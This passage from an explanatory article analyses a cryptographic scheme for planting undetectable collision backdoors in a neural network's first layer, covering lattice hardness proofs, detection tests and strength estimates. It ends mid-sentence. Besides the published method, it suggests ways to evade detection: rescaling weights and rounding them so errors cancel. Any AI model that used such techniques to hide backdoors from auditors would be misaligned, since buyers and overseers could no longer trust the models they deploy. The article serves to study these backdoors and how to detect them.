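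These collisions exist even when the trainer is honest. An honestly drawn first layer that compresses strongly also shrinks some vectors almost to nothing, and the honest trainer can't find them either. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that every model meeting their three conditions therefore contains collisions that no efficient algorithm can find. A dishonest trainer adds one more such vector and knows what it is.

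The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives another way to see this. It covers a set of vectors only if their number is at most exponential in m, but the number of whole-number vectors with entries up to B is exponential in n. When n is much larger than m, the matrix must therefore shrink some of these vectors drastically.

Bogdanov and colleagues asked how much of the lemma's guarantee still holds against an adversary who picks the vector after seeing the matrix but has limited computing time. If their threshold is right, an efficient adversary can't find a vector that the matrix shrinks by much more than a factor of B√(n/m), even though far worse ones exist. They used this to build a compressing function for data such as greyscale images. An efficient adversary who knows the function still can't find two images whose distance it distorts by more than a set factor. But that factor is large. Leaving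 out constants, it is about 2,500 for 1,000-pixel images compressed to 100 outputs, and the guarantee becomes meaningless at about 8,000.

### A difference in time, not information

The outsider already has all the information needed to find a collision, because the matrix determines which vectors are solutions. With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, checking a candidate takes 100,000 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

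An exhaustive search would therefore find a list of signs at least as good as the trainer's z, though it might not be z. The trainer sets κ close to the level where solutions run out, but a matrix has many solutions when κ is only a modest constant factor above that level. If κ is twice 2 to the power −n/m, for example, the counting formula gives about 10²⁰ solutions for this layer. Any of them would give the outsider collisions for every input, as z does for the trainer.

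This is why Bogdanov and colleagues compare the trainer only with efficient outsiders. They define a backdoor's strength as the smallest output distance an efficient outsider can reach, divided by the distance the trainer reaches. If outsiders had unlimited computing time, the strength could never exceed 1. Exhaustive search is impractical, so the trainer's advantage depends on whether a much faster method exists. Such a method would also work on models already in use, because anyone who had kept a copy of the weights could run it on them.

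## What does the claim of hardness rest on?

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that anyone with a fast method for finding collisions could also solve problems about lattices that have resisted decades of work. Their argument is a *reduction*, which turns a hypothetical program for one problem into a program for another, so if the second problem is hard, the first must be hard too. This reduction goes from the model to its first-layer matrix, then to an honestly drawn matrix, and finally to lattices. The result is conditional, and nobody has proved outright that a fast method for finding collisions doesn't exist.

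### From the model to its first layer

Suppose an outsider has a program that takes a complete model and returns a collision. Someone who has only a matrix A can run the ordinary training routine on A to get the later layers. They then run the program on the finished model to get two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and subtract one from the other.

The lower bound α limits how much the later layers can shrink distances, so the difference x₁ − x₂ solves the perceptron problem for A. For example, if α is 0.1 and the program finds outputs 0.001 apart, every entry of A(x₁ − x₂) is at most 0.01.

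The argument works only because the training routine is efficient and doesn't require the backdoor vector. Otherwise, someone who had only the matrix couldn't build the model. The argument makes no other use of the routine, so the theorem allows any training data and any way of fitting the later layers, as long as those layers always meet the bi-Lipschitz condition. The penalty in the Fashion-MNIST demonstration encourages this but doesn't guarantee it.

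### From planted matrices to honest ones

The outsider's program works on tampered models, but the results about lattices concern honest Gaussian matrices. The program might succeed by exploiting some trace of the tampering, and then we would learn nothing about honest matrices from its success.

The two kinds of matrix are hard to tell apart, but that doesn't settle the question. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best test for distinguishing them has an advantage of √(m/n), which is 0.1 for a layer with 100 inputs per output. A program's chance of success could therefore be about 0.1 lower on honest matrices than on planted ones, so a program that worked on 5% of planted models might work on no honest ones.

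Bogdanov and colleagues use an inequality that limits the loss in a different way:

chance on honest matrices ≥ (chance on planted matrices)² / C.

Here C is a number that approaches 1 as the layer grows and compresses more strongly. A 5% chance on planted matrices now implies a chance of nearly 0.25% on honest ones. Squaring makes the chance much smaller, but a non-negligible chance stays non-negligible. For example, 1/n³ becomes 1/n⁶, which is still 1 divided by a fixed power of n.

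### From a random matrix to any lattice

A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of a few *basis vectors*. The same lattice has many bases, and some of them make its short vectors hard to spot. For example, the vectors (7, 3) and (9, 4) are about 8 and 10 units long, but 4 times the first minus 3 times the second is (1, 0). The original two vectors generate every point with whole-number coordinates.

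Finding short vectors in a lattice is easy in two dimensions, but no known method quickly finds vectors close to the shortest possible in hundreds of dimensions. In the *shortest independent vectors problem*, the task is to take a basis of a lattice in m dimensions and find m linearly independent lattice vectors, the longest of which is at most γ times as long as it has to be. The number γ is called the approximation factor, and a larger γ makes the problem easier.

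Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that an efficient solver for random matrices with m rows would solve this problem for every lattice in m dimensions. They adapted a technique that cryptographers have developed since 1996. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Draw n random noise vectors from a Gaussian distribution somewhat wider than the lattice's own short vectors.
2. Write each noise vector as a combination of the basis vectors, and keep only the fractional parts of the coefficients.
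3. Add random whole numbers to these fractions so that they follow a Gaussian distribution, and rescale them. Each noise vector gives one column of a matrix A.
4. Give A to the solver, which returns a list x of signs that makes every entry of Ax small.
5. Add or subtract the original noise vectors according to the signs in x. The sum lies near a lattice point, and Ax gives the exact correction needed to reach it.

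The second step removes the structure of the lattice. The fractional parts give a noise vector's position within one cell of the lattice. If the noise is wide enough, every position in the cell is almost equally likely, whatever the lattice looks like. The solver's input is therefore a matrix that is practically indistinguishable from a truly random one, so the solver succeeds about as often on difficult lattices as on easy ones.

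The basis above shows how the answer leads back to the lattice. Let the noise vectors be (0.6, −0.3) and (0.41, 0.3). The first equals 5.1 times (7, 3) minus 3.9 times (9, 4). The second equals −1.06 times (7, 3) plus 0.87 times (9, 4). Adding or subtracting suitable whole numbers turns these coefficients into the columns (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.06, −0.13). (The example leaves out the rescaling, and a real matrix would have many more columns than rows.)

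Suppose the solver returns +1 for both signs. The columns add up to (0.04, −0.03), which is small, and the noise vectors add up to (1.01, 0). The correction is 0.04 times (7, 3) minus 0.03 times (9, 4), which is (0.01, 0). Subtracting it from the noise sum leaves (1, 0), a lattice vector much shorter than either basis vector.

The new vector is short because its length comes from two small contributions, the noise and the correction. The length of the noise depends on the lattice's short vectors, so a bad basis doesn't increase it. The correction does depend on the basis, but its length stays below one eighth of that of the longest vector found so far, which requires every entry of Ax to be below about 1/(8m ln m). Repeating the procedure replaces long vectors with shorter ones until the noise dominates. In the full proof, the new vector also has to land near a chosen target point so that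 the procedure can collect vectors in independent directions.

### What a worst-case assumption adds

Cryptographers usually have to assume directly that a problem is hard on average, as they do with factoring. The lattice assumption is weaker. It is only that every efficient algorithm fails on some lattices, even if it succeeds on almost all of them. The reduction then implies that the problem is hard on random Gaussian matrices, because a solver that worked on even one in a thousand of them could be used to solve the lattice problem on every lattice. Its user could keep drawing fresh noise and checking the answers until one was correct.

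Vafa and Vaikuntanathan note that in a 2021 survey of the overlap gap property, David Gamarnik called for a reduction from worst-case problems as the most compelling evidence of hardness.

### Learning with errors

A second proof relies on the hardness of *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced and that now underlies much of lattice cryptography. The task is to find a secret list of numbers, given many equations that are each slightly wrong. The equations might be 2s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 8 and 4s₁ + s₂ ≈ 16, where only remainders after division by 17 count. The secret (3, 5) gives 7 and 0, so each equation is off by 1. Without the errors, school algebra would solve the equations. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, no efficient method is known.

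In 2021 Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang defined a continuous version of the learning with errors problem that suits Gaussian matrices. Each column a of the matrix comes with a number b, the fractional part of s·a plus a small error, where s is a secret vector. The task is to tell these numbers from uniformly random fractions.

Suppose a solver finds a list x of bounded whole numbers that makes Ax small. Multiplying each b by the matching entry of x and adding the results gives a whole number plus two small terms, s·(Ax) and a combination of the errors. The total is therefore close to a whole number. If the b's were random fractions, the total could fall anywhere between two whole numbers. The solver could therefore distinguish these cases and break continuous LWE, which earlier work had shown to be as hard as worst-case lattice problems.

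The calculation also shows why the hardness results need whole-number inputs. Taking the fractional part of b discards an unknown whole number. Multiplying that number by another whole number gives a whole number, so the discarded part doesn't affect how close the total is to a whole number. Multiplying it by a fraction could change that distance, and the test would no longer work. The direct proof from lattices also relies on the product of two whole numbers being whole.

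Bogdanov and colleagues took this second route, which covers much less accurate solvers, in their 2025 paper on random matrices. The backdoor paper assumes that no efficient algorithm can bring every entry of Ax below 1/m^ε, where ε is any small positive constant. For m = 100 outputs, this threshold is a little below 1, whereas the direct proof covers only solvers that bring every entry below about 0.0003.

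The better bound needs a different assumption. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan explain that the route through continuous LWE requires either that quantum computers can't efficiently find short lattice vectors, or that ordinary computers can't efficiently solve the related yes-or-no problems, such as deciding whether short vectors exist. They prefer their direct proof because it assumes only that ordinary computers can't efficiently find the vectors.

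### Where the proof stops

Nobody has proven that the lattice problems are hard, and they wouldn't be if P equalled NP. Checking a proposed collision is quick, and P = NP would mean that every solution that is quick to check is also quick to find. But proving that P differs from NP wouldn't be enough to establish the backdoor's security, because nobody has shown that the lattice problems are NP-hard at the approximation factors used here.

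The direct proof comes close to matching the best known algorithm only when the layer has vastly more inputs than outputs. That algorithm reaches a κ of about √(m/n). To rule out a solver that reaches m/n, a much smaller κ, the published proof needs about 140 billion inputs for a layer with 100 outputs. Ruling out solvers with κ closer to √(m/n) would require even more inputs.

Hardness for a first layer with a single output rests on a stronger assumption. The proof uses the Chinese remainder theorem to pack a position in a lattice of many dimensions into one number. This works only if the list of numbers is extremely long compared with the dimension of the lattice. An efficient algorithm for the list problem would therefore give only a slow algorithm for the lattice problem, with a running time exponential in roughly the square root of the dimension. To rule out an efficient algorithm for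 the list, the proof must assume that lattice problems resist even such *subexponential* algorithms. With the constants in the published proof, a list of a million numbers corresponds to a lattice of only about four dimensions, where short vectors are easy to find.

The theorem also gives no running time for any particular model. According to the theorem, an outsider's chance of success eventually becomes negligible as the layer grows, but the theorem doesn't specify how large the layer must be. It would still be true if someone could find collisions in every 784-input model within a minute. Cryptographers who need a concrete level of security estimate it separately, from the computation required by the best known attacks at the sizes they plan to use.

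### How well the lattice assumption has held up

The best known methods descend from the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan describe the methods' trade-off between accuracy and time with an adjustable number k. In d dimensions, the methods reach an approximation factor of about 2^(d/k) in about 2^k steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in both exponents. With 10,000 dimensions and k = 100, the factor and the number of steps are both about 2^100. Reducing the factor to 2^10, or about a thousand, takes about 2^1,000 steps.

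For a first layer with many outputs, the proof needs only the more cautious of two assumptions, that no algorithm reaches a polynomial approximation factor in polynomial time. Known methods need exponential time for this, so the assumption has a wide margin. The other assumption, used for a single output, rules out results only slightly better than those of known methods. Reducing the exponent from the square root of the dimension to its cube root would refute it.

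Outsiders can also run lattice methods directly on the model, since a good x corresponds to a short vector in a lattice built from A. This limits how small a trainer can make κ, because LLL is guaranteed to find the backdoor vector if it stands out too much. Bogdanov and colleagues tested LLL on single-layer networks with up to 50 inputs and a 10:3 ratio of inputs to outputs. LLL did not find the planted vector as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). For 50 inputs and 15 outputs, that limit is 0.00001, while the trainer's usual setting is about 0.1.

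The paper predicts that rounding errors will defeat LLL beyond 50 inputs, whatever the value of κ. This seems too confident, because an attacker can store more digits, and cryptanalysts run stronger lattice methods in well over 100 dimensions. The tests show that the simplest lattice attack fails on small examples, but they don't show how well a determined attacker would do against a layer of realistic size.

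The problems have received far more scrutiny than the backdoor, because new cryptographic standards depend on close relatives of them. Two of the three standards that NIST published in August 2024 to withstand quantum computers rely on lattices. ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, uses a form of LWE. ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures, uses LWE and the related problem of finding short whole-number solutions to equations. Both use lattices with extra symmetry to save space and time, so an attack that exploited the symmetry could break the standards without affecting the general lattices in the backdoor proof.

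In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that would have solved LWE efficiently for a wide range of settings. It would also have efficiently solved lattice problems in d dimensions at approximation factors of about d^4.5. Chen noted that the algorithm couldn't break the standards, because they use settings with relatively more error. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in one step. Chen said he didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the claim.

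Had the algorithm worked, it would have undermined part of the case for the backdoor. The approximation factor in the direct proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, so for a layer with more than about m^4.5 inputs, the proof would no longer have given any assurance against an outsider with a large quantum computer. Bogdanov and colleagues write that breaking the assumptions behind their construction would have sweeping consequences across modern computing. That would be true of a practical attack on LWE at the settings used in the standards, but a weaker result could invalidate their proof for some layers without breaking the standards.

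They also write that neural networks have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme and that nobody expects them to. The second part is a forecast, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. The theorem allows the outsider to use any efficient method, so an AI system that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer faces the same limit as a human attacker. The system could get past that limit by discovering a better lattice algorithm, which would show that the assumption was false. It could also find collisions in models too small for the theorem to cover, even if the assumption is true.

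## Can anyone detect that the vector was planted?

A customer who can't use the backdoor may still want to know whether it exists. A detection test examines a model and labels it "planted" or "honest". Its *advantage* is the share of planted models it labels "planted" minus the share of honest models it labels "planted". A coin toss has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The *total variation distance* between planted and honest models is the largest advantage any test can have after examining one model, however long the test runs.

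Only the first layer matters for detection, because the rest of the training is the same for honest and dishonest trainers and doesn't use the secret. The model's behaviour therefore can't reveal more than the first-layer matrix does. If the distance is 0.01, the average accuracy of planted models is within one percentage point of that of honest models on any task.

### Matrices with more solutions come up too often

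The whole planted matrix is not exactly Gaussian, even though each row is a Gaussian row that meets one extra condition. The trainer first picks a list of signs, z, and some matrices work with more choices of z than others. A matrix that works with six choices has six chances to come up, compared with two for a matrix that works with only two.

A single row with four entries is enough to show the effect. Suppose its product with z must lie within 0.05 of zero. The row from the earlier example, (0.78, −0.18, 1.22, 0.28), has two solutions, z and −z. The row (1, 1, 1, 1) has six, since any list with two +1s and two −1s gives zero. The row (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has none, because the first entry outweighs the others. Gaussian rows have 0.32 solutions on average. A dishonest trainer is therefore about 6 times as likely as an honest trainer to draw a row very close to the first and 19 times as likely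 to draw a row very close to the second, and never draws the third.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove the general rule. Let N(A) be the number of lists of signs that bring every entry of Az within κ√n of zero, and let E[N] be its average over honest matrices. Then

planted density of A = honest density of A × N(A) / E[N],

where the density measures how likely a trainer is to draw a matrix very close to A. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, planted and honest matrices would have identical distributions. A test can only exploit the variation in N(A).

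Mathematicians and physicists had studied this variation for a different reason. They use planted matrices to learn about matrices without a planted solution, because a matrix built around a known solution is easier to analyse. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023), for example, plants a vector in Gaussian rows just as the trainer does. The conclusions carry over only if the two kinds of matrix are similar enough. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021) explains that more conclusions carry over when the number of solutions clusters more tightly around its typical value.

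*Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) left the necessary similarity as a conjecture. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proved it for matrices of random +1s and −1s with a fixed ratio of rows to columns. As these matrices grow, the distribution of the logarithm of N(A)/E[N] approaches a bell curve of fixed width. So no test can become almost certain to be right, but some tests may keep a modest advantage at every size. Bogdanov and colleagues wanted a stronger result for Gaussian matrices, namely that the advantage shrinks to zero.

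### A limit on every test

They measure the variation by the ratio of E[N²] to E[N]², which is 1 if the number of solutions never varies. This ratio is also the number C in the inequality that links an outsider's chances on planted and honest matrices. Its logarithm is the *Rényi divergence* D₂ between the two distributions, and a standard inequality turns it into a limit on every test:

total variation distance ≤ √(D₂/2).

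A ratio of 1.02, for example, gives a divergence of about 0.02, so no test can have an advantage above 0.1.

N² is the number of pairs of solutions, so E[N²] is the sum, over all pairs of sign lists, of the probability that both lists succeed on the same matrix. If the two successes were independent for every pair, the ratio would be exactly 1. But two lists with overlap ρ have correlated products with each row. Bogdanov and colleagues show that this correlation makes a joint success more likely by a factor of up to (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2).

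Pairs of similar lists have by far the largest factors. With n = 1,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs, a pair with an overlap of 0.5 has a factor of about 1.8 million. But fewer than one pair in 10⁵⁷ overlaps that much, so these pairs contribute almost nothing to the ratio. A typical pair is nearly orthogonal, with an overlap of about ±0.03 and a factor of about 1.05. Nearly all pairs are like this, so they raise the whole ratio to about 1.05. In general, they add about m/(2n) to the ratio, which makes the total variation distance roughly proportional to √(m/n).

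The published bound is slightly weaker. It has an extra factor of log(n/m) under the square root, because the proof uses one cautious estimate for a wide range of overlaps. It also has a term that accounts for lists paired with themselves or near copies and shrinks exponentially as the number of outputs grows. With a fixed number of outputs this term doesn't shrink, so the trainer has to accept a κ larger by some fixed power of n. The bound on the distance is then of order √(log n / n).

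Older cryptographic constructions have less of this problem. Bogdanov and colleagues give the example of Pedersen's hash function, which has the same number of solutions for every instance, so a planted solution is undetectable. Ajtai's lattice-based hash function multiplies by a table, as the first layer does, but keeps only remainders after division. This makes the outputs of two different inputs independent, so the number of solutions varies little. A neural network works with ordinary numbers and keeps similar inputs close together, so its outputs are correlated and the number of solutions varies more. An advantage of √(m/n) is larger than the negligible advantage cryptographers usually require.

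### Adding up the squares

A simple test that adds up the squares of all the entries of A comes close to the limit. If no vector was planted, the expected total is mn, because each entry has an average square of 1.

A row's sum of squares is its squared length, which also equals the sum of its squared components along any n perpendicular directions. Planting reduces the component along z to almost nothing and leaves the others unchanged, so each row's sum of squares falls by about 1 on average, and the whole matrix's falls by about m. In the earlier four-entry example, the sum fell only from 2.27 to 2.21 because the row's product with z was already small. The tester doesn't need to know z, since the average drop in the total is the same whichever direction the trainer chose.

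Random variation mostly hides the shortfall. The total has a standard deviation of √(2mn), so a shortfall of m is √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. The test in the paper labels a matrix "planted" if its total is below mn − m/2, halfway between the two expected totals. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this test's advantage is of order √(m/n), so no other test can improve on it by much more than a logarithmic factor.

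With a million inputs and 1,000 outputs, the total without planting is about a billion, give or take 45,000, and planting lowers it by 1,000. At this size √(m/n) is 0.03, but it is 0.57 for the layer in the Fashion-MNIST demonstration, which has 784 inputs and 256 outputs. The theorem guarantees little for that layer, especially since it leaves out a constant factor. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact figures for future work. The table gives rough estimates based on their formulas, assuming that κ is a few times 2^(−n/m).

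| Inputs and outputs | √(m/n) | Shortfall in standard deviations | Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | Limit for any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 and 256 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 16% | 23% |
| 1,000 and 100 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 9% | 12% |
| 10,000 and 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 and 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

An advantage of 16% means, for example, that the test flags 58% of planted matrices and 42% of honest ones. A customer couldn't accuse anyone from this evidence, but the planting still isn't undetectable in the theorem's sense. Making the layer larger doesn't help the trainer hide the planting if the ratio of inputs to outputs stays at about three to one.

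The test also depends on the exact scale of the weights. With 784 inputs, an honest trainer whose random numbers were 0.06% too small would produce the same shortfall. A dishonest trainer could exploit this by multiplying every entry by about 1 + 1/(2n), which brings the expected total back to mn and barely changes Az. Bogdanov and colleagues don't discuss this variant.

Subtler traces would probably remain. The matrices that Abbe and colleagues studied give an idea of how faint they might be. Every entry in those matrices is +1 or −1, so the sum of squares is always exactly mn and can't reveal planting. One remaining signal is the sum, over every pair of rows and pair of columns, of the product of the four entries where they cross. When κ is small, planting shifts the scaled sum by about m/n, and the standard deviation is 2. For a ratio like the demonstration layer's, the shift is 0.16 standard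 deviations instead of 0.40.

### A buyer with several models

The theorem limits what a tester can learn from one model, but a large customer may buy many from the same trainer. The following arithmetic isn't in the paper. Suppose the trainer draws a new secret vector for each of k models. The expected shortfalls add up to km, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to √(2kmn), so the signal is √(km/(2n)) standard deviations.

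For the demonstration layer, 25 models give a signal of two standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the expected totals gives the wrong answer about one time in six. With 100 models, the signal is four standard deviations and the answer is wrong about one time in 44. For a layer with a million inputs and 1,000 outputs, even a signal of two standard deviations would take 8,000 models.

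These figures assume that the trainer planted a vector in every model, didn't rescale the weights, and drew each model's first layer separately. Fine-tuned versions of one model share the same frozen matrix, so they add no evidence.

A trainer who reused the same vector would run a much greater risk of detection. The buyer could stack the first layers into one tall table, in which every row is nearly orthogonal to z. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, study data of almost exactly this kind, in which random vectors vary less along one hidden direction than along all others. They describe an efficient test from earlier work, based on the smallest eigenvalue of a table computed from the data. This eigenvalue measures how much the vectors vary along the direction where they vary least. If the vectors hardly vary along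 the hidden direction, the test becomes reliable once the stacked table has more rows than columns.

Four models of the demonstration's size have 1,024 rows in total but only 784 columns. When κ is small, the direction the test finds would also be very close to z's, so the buyer could read the secret from the signs of its entries. A careful trainer therefore needs a new vector for every model.

### Much smaller values of κ

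A trainer who wants stronger collisions can set κ far below the usual 2^(−n/m), but the planting then stops being statistically undetectable.

With 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and a κ of 0.0001, a tenth of the usual level, an honest matrix has about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ solutions on average. Almost no honest matrix has even one, so an exhaustive search would reveal the planting. The trainer would have to rely on *computational* undetectability: no efficient test can detect the difference, though a slow one might. Bogdanov and colleagues call this "quite plausible" but leave the question open.

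There is some evidence for their conjecture. The sum-of-squares test hardly improves as κ shrinks, because planting has already removed nearly all of each row's component along z. Bandeira and colleagues studied a much larger family of tests that includes this one. Each test computes a *low-degree polynomial*, a sum of terms that each multiply only a limited number of matrix entries. When there are fewer rows than columns, no polynomial in the family reliably separates planted from honest data. Their result covers such high degrees that they expect any reliable test to take nearly exponential time.

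The result would also rule out an efficient audit that proves, for most honest matrices, that no list of signs has such small products. The audit could never prove this for a planted matrix, because the planted signs do have such small products, so it would reliably distinguish planted matrices from honest ones.

This evidence doesn't settle the conjecture. Bandeira and colleagues keep both the ratio of rows to columns and the variation along the hidden direction fixed as the data grow, whereas the trainer wants κ to shrink. They consider only tests that are almost always right, so they don't rule out a test with, say, a 30% advantage. They also rely on the unproven principle that every efficient algorithm fails if low-degree polynomials fail. They expect this principle to hold only for structures that survive a little added noise, and a very small κ makes the planted structure fragile.

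Lattice algorithms can exploit such fragile structures. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) proves that the LLL algorithm efficiently finds a planted vector in a setting where low-degree polynomials fail. In one case, the hidden vector is a list of signs whose product with a single random row is exactly zero. This is the backdoor with one output and κ = 0. *High Dimensional Linear Regression using Lattice Basis Reduction* (Gamarnik and Zadik, 2018) proves that a method based on LLL can recover a hidden vector of fractions with a common denominator, even from one observation, if the noise is small enough.

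The conjecture can therefore hold only for a limited range of κ. A rough count suggests that LLL is guaranteed to find z once κ falls below about 2^(−n²/2m). For 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, that is 2^−5,000, while solutions that nobody planted stop existing below about 2^−10. Nobody knows where between these two values efficient detection becomes possible, and LLL often succeeds at larger κ than its guarantee covers.

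A very small κ also undermines the proof that outsiders can't find collisions, which works only if C isn't too large. In the example with 10⁻¹⁰⁹ solutions, C is at least 10¹⁰⁹, so the inequality linking planted and honest matrices is no longer useful.

The conjecture would give a much weaker guarantee than the original theorem, which makes an outsider's chance of finding a collision negligible. Anyone can check a collision, so an efficient program that found collisions in planted models but almost never in honest ones would itself be an efficient test for planting. If no efficient test had an advantage above about √(m/n), the program's success rate on planted models couldn't be much higher than that.

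Bogdanov and colleagues report one experiment on efficient detection. They planted a vector in a matrix with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, then applied the D'Agostino–Pearson test, a standard check of whether data follow a Gaussian distribution, to each row. Every p-value was above 0.1, so no row looked unusual for Gaussian data. κ was around a billionth, compared with a usual setting of about 0.1 for a layer of this shape.

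The result is weak evidence because the test examines one row at a time. Even at this κ, a single honest row of 100 numbers has about 10²¹ solutions, so one row alone reveals little about whether a vector was planted. Only the existence of a solution shared by all 30 rows reveals the planting. The test also checks only the distribution's shape, such as whether it is lopsided, and ignores its average and scale.

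In these experiments the secret vector was all +1s, which made no difference to the search algorithms being compared. But it made every row of the matrix add up to almost exactly zero, whereas a row of 100 Gaussian numbers with no planted vector typically has a sum about 10 away from zero. Adding up each row would have exposed the planted vector immediately, but the normality test missed it.

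## How large is the advantage at real sizes?

A backdoor's strength is the smallest output distance an efficient outsider can reach divided by the smallest the trainer can reach. At a strength of 1,000, the outsider's closest pair of outputs is 1,000 times as far apart as the trainer's. At 1 or below, the trainer's secret gives no advantage by this measure.

Nobody can work out the smallest distance directly, because that would mean knowing every efficient algorithm, including those not yet invented. The theorem instead takes a distance that outsiders can't reach if lattice problems are hard, and divides it by a distance that the trainer is sure to reach. Up to a constant factor, the result is

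strength ≥ α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

Here d is the depth, counting the first layer, and α is now the leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs, no longer the lower bound for all the later layers together. For the theorem to apply, the largest factor by which each later weight matrix stretches a vector must be at most γ times the smallest. The small positive constant ε comes from the hardness assumption.

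The factor 2^(n/m) comes from the usual setting of κ, and dividing by √n and √m turns κ into a distance between outputs. The remaining factors allow for the worst case, in which the later layers stretch the trainer's pair and shrink the outsider's as much as possible.

Bogdanov and colleagues illustrate the bound with a family of growing networks. A network with n inputs has √n outputs in its first layer and a depth of n^(1/4). Its slope is at least 0.01, and γ is at most 2^(n^(1/5)). The strength then grows exponentially with the number of first-layer outputs. A network with 10,000 inputs has 100 of these outputs and ten layers. If the slope is 0.01 and γ is 1, the bound is about 10³⁰ divided by 10²⁰ for depth and by 1,000 for the square roots, or roughly 10 million. The bound falls to 25,000 when γ is 2, and to 10⁻¹⁰ when γ is 79, the largest value the example allows at this size. At the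 largest allowed γ, the bound exceeds 1 only for networks with more than about 66,000 inputs.

### Putting numbers into the bound

The figures in the next table are calculated from the formula and don't appear in the paper. They leave out the unknown constant and the factor m^ε, and are based on a slope of 0.01 and perfectly conditioned later matrices. The row with 150,528 inputs corresponds to a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

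| Inputs and outputs | Before the cost of depth | Depth two | Depth three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 and 256 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 and 100 | 3 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30,000 and 1,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 150,528 and 4,096 | 5 million | 500 | 5 |
| 10,000 and 100 | 10²⁷ | 10²³ | 10²¹ |

The bound depends far more on the compression ratio than on the size of the layer. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, it would stay above 1 through a dozen layers. With 30,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it falls below 1 at the third layer. For the Fashion-MNIST layer, with 784 inputs and 256 outputs, it is below 1 even before accounting for later layers, so the theorem does not guarantee any advantage. To bring the bound above 1 for these pictures, a trainer would have to cut the 256 outputs to 96 before accounting for depth, to 37 at depth two, or to 28 at depth three. The later layers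 would then have much less information about each picture.

The formula gives the worst case for how much depth reduces the trainer's advantage, because it compares the outsider's best input with the trainer's worst. An outsider can find an input whose first-layer outputs are all well below zero, so that the first leaky ReLU shrinks small differences around it by a factor of 100. If the trainer added z to the same input, that leaky ReLU would shrink the trainer's difference by 100 too, but the formula doesn't account for this. When about half the values entering a leaky ReLU are negative, a typical difference shrinks only to about 0.7 of its length. A steeper slope also helps the trainer. At a slope of 0.5, the bound for the layer with 30,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would still be about 190 at depth ten.

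Number formats can reduce the trainer's advantage more than depth does. For the same layer, κ is about 10⁻⁹, but storing the weights as ordinary 16-bit numbers rounds each one by about 0.0002. These errors add up along z like any other random numbers, which raises κ to about 0.0002 and lowers the bound from 200,000 to about 1. With 32-bit weights, the bound would be around 7,000. A trainer can store more digits, as the proof allows. The trainer might also choose whether to round each weight up or down so that the errors cancel along z, though the published procedure doesn't include this step.

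### What one pixel can do

The formula gives a floor for the strength, and a simple attack gives a ceiling. An outsider can change a single input number by 1, which moves the first layer's output by one column of A, a distance of about √m. At the usual κ, adding z typically moves it by √(mn)/(√3 · 2^(n/m)), where the √3 appears because the products with z are spread evenly over their allowed range. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a strength of at most about

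√3 · 2^(n/m) / √n

in the first layer. With 30,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the strength therefore lies between about 200,000 and 11 million before the later layers, if the ignored constants are close to 1.

For the Fashion-MNIST layer, the ceiling is about 0.5. If the trainer keeps κ at the usual level, adding z typically moves the first-layer output by 31, while changing the best single pixel by one grey level moves it by about 14. By the paper's definition, anyone can then find a stronger collision than the trainer.

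The definition counts a one-pixel change as a collision, though a weak one, since the two pictures are nearly identical. Larger changes make a fairer test, but at this size the outsider can find those collisions too.

### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues trained their embedding network on 60,000 pictures and tested it on another 10,000, with 89% accuracy. This result shows that a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something useful, but it doesn't measure the backdoor's strength.

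The researchers added a scaled-up version of z to make the change to each picture larger. They write that the embeddings of a picture and its altered copy can still be orders of magnitude closer than those of two pictures of the same type of clothing, depending on how much undetectability the trainer wants.

At the usual κ of 0.12, the formulas imply that z changes the first layer's output by roughly 31, whereas a random list of signs changes it by roughly 448. The outputs for the trainer's pair are therefore about 14 times closer together than they would be for a random change of the same size. For an advantage of several orders of magnitude, the trainer needs a much smaller κ, at which the proof of undetectability no longer applies.

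Scaling z up also scales up the gap between the outputs. If z changes every pixel by 10 grey levels, the first-layer gap grows from 31 to 310. When an outsider uses kernel rounding, only the rounding errors affect the output, and they move it by about 130 however large the rounded vector is. If that vector's entries are typically around 10, the outsider's two pictures differ as much as the trainer's, but their first-layer outputs are less than half as far apart.

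The two methods break even when the trainer multiplies z by 1/(2κ), which is about 4 for this layer. With nine inputs per output, the break-even point rises to 256 grey levels, more than an 8-bit picture allows, so the trainer beats kernel rounding for changes of any permitted size. The demonstration has only three inputs per output, so its altered pictures don't establish an advantage over outsiders, though they do show how the trainer uses the backdoor.

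### Four searches for a better vector

Bogdanov and colleagues tested outsiders' searches separately, on single layers without the rest of a network. They planted a vector in matrices with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs, and ran three algorithms that look for a competing list of −1s, 0s and +1s:

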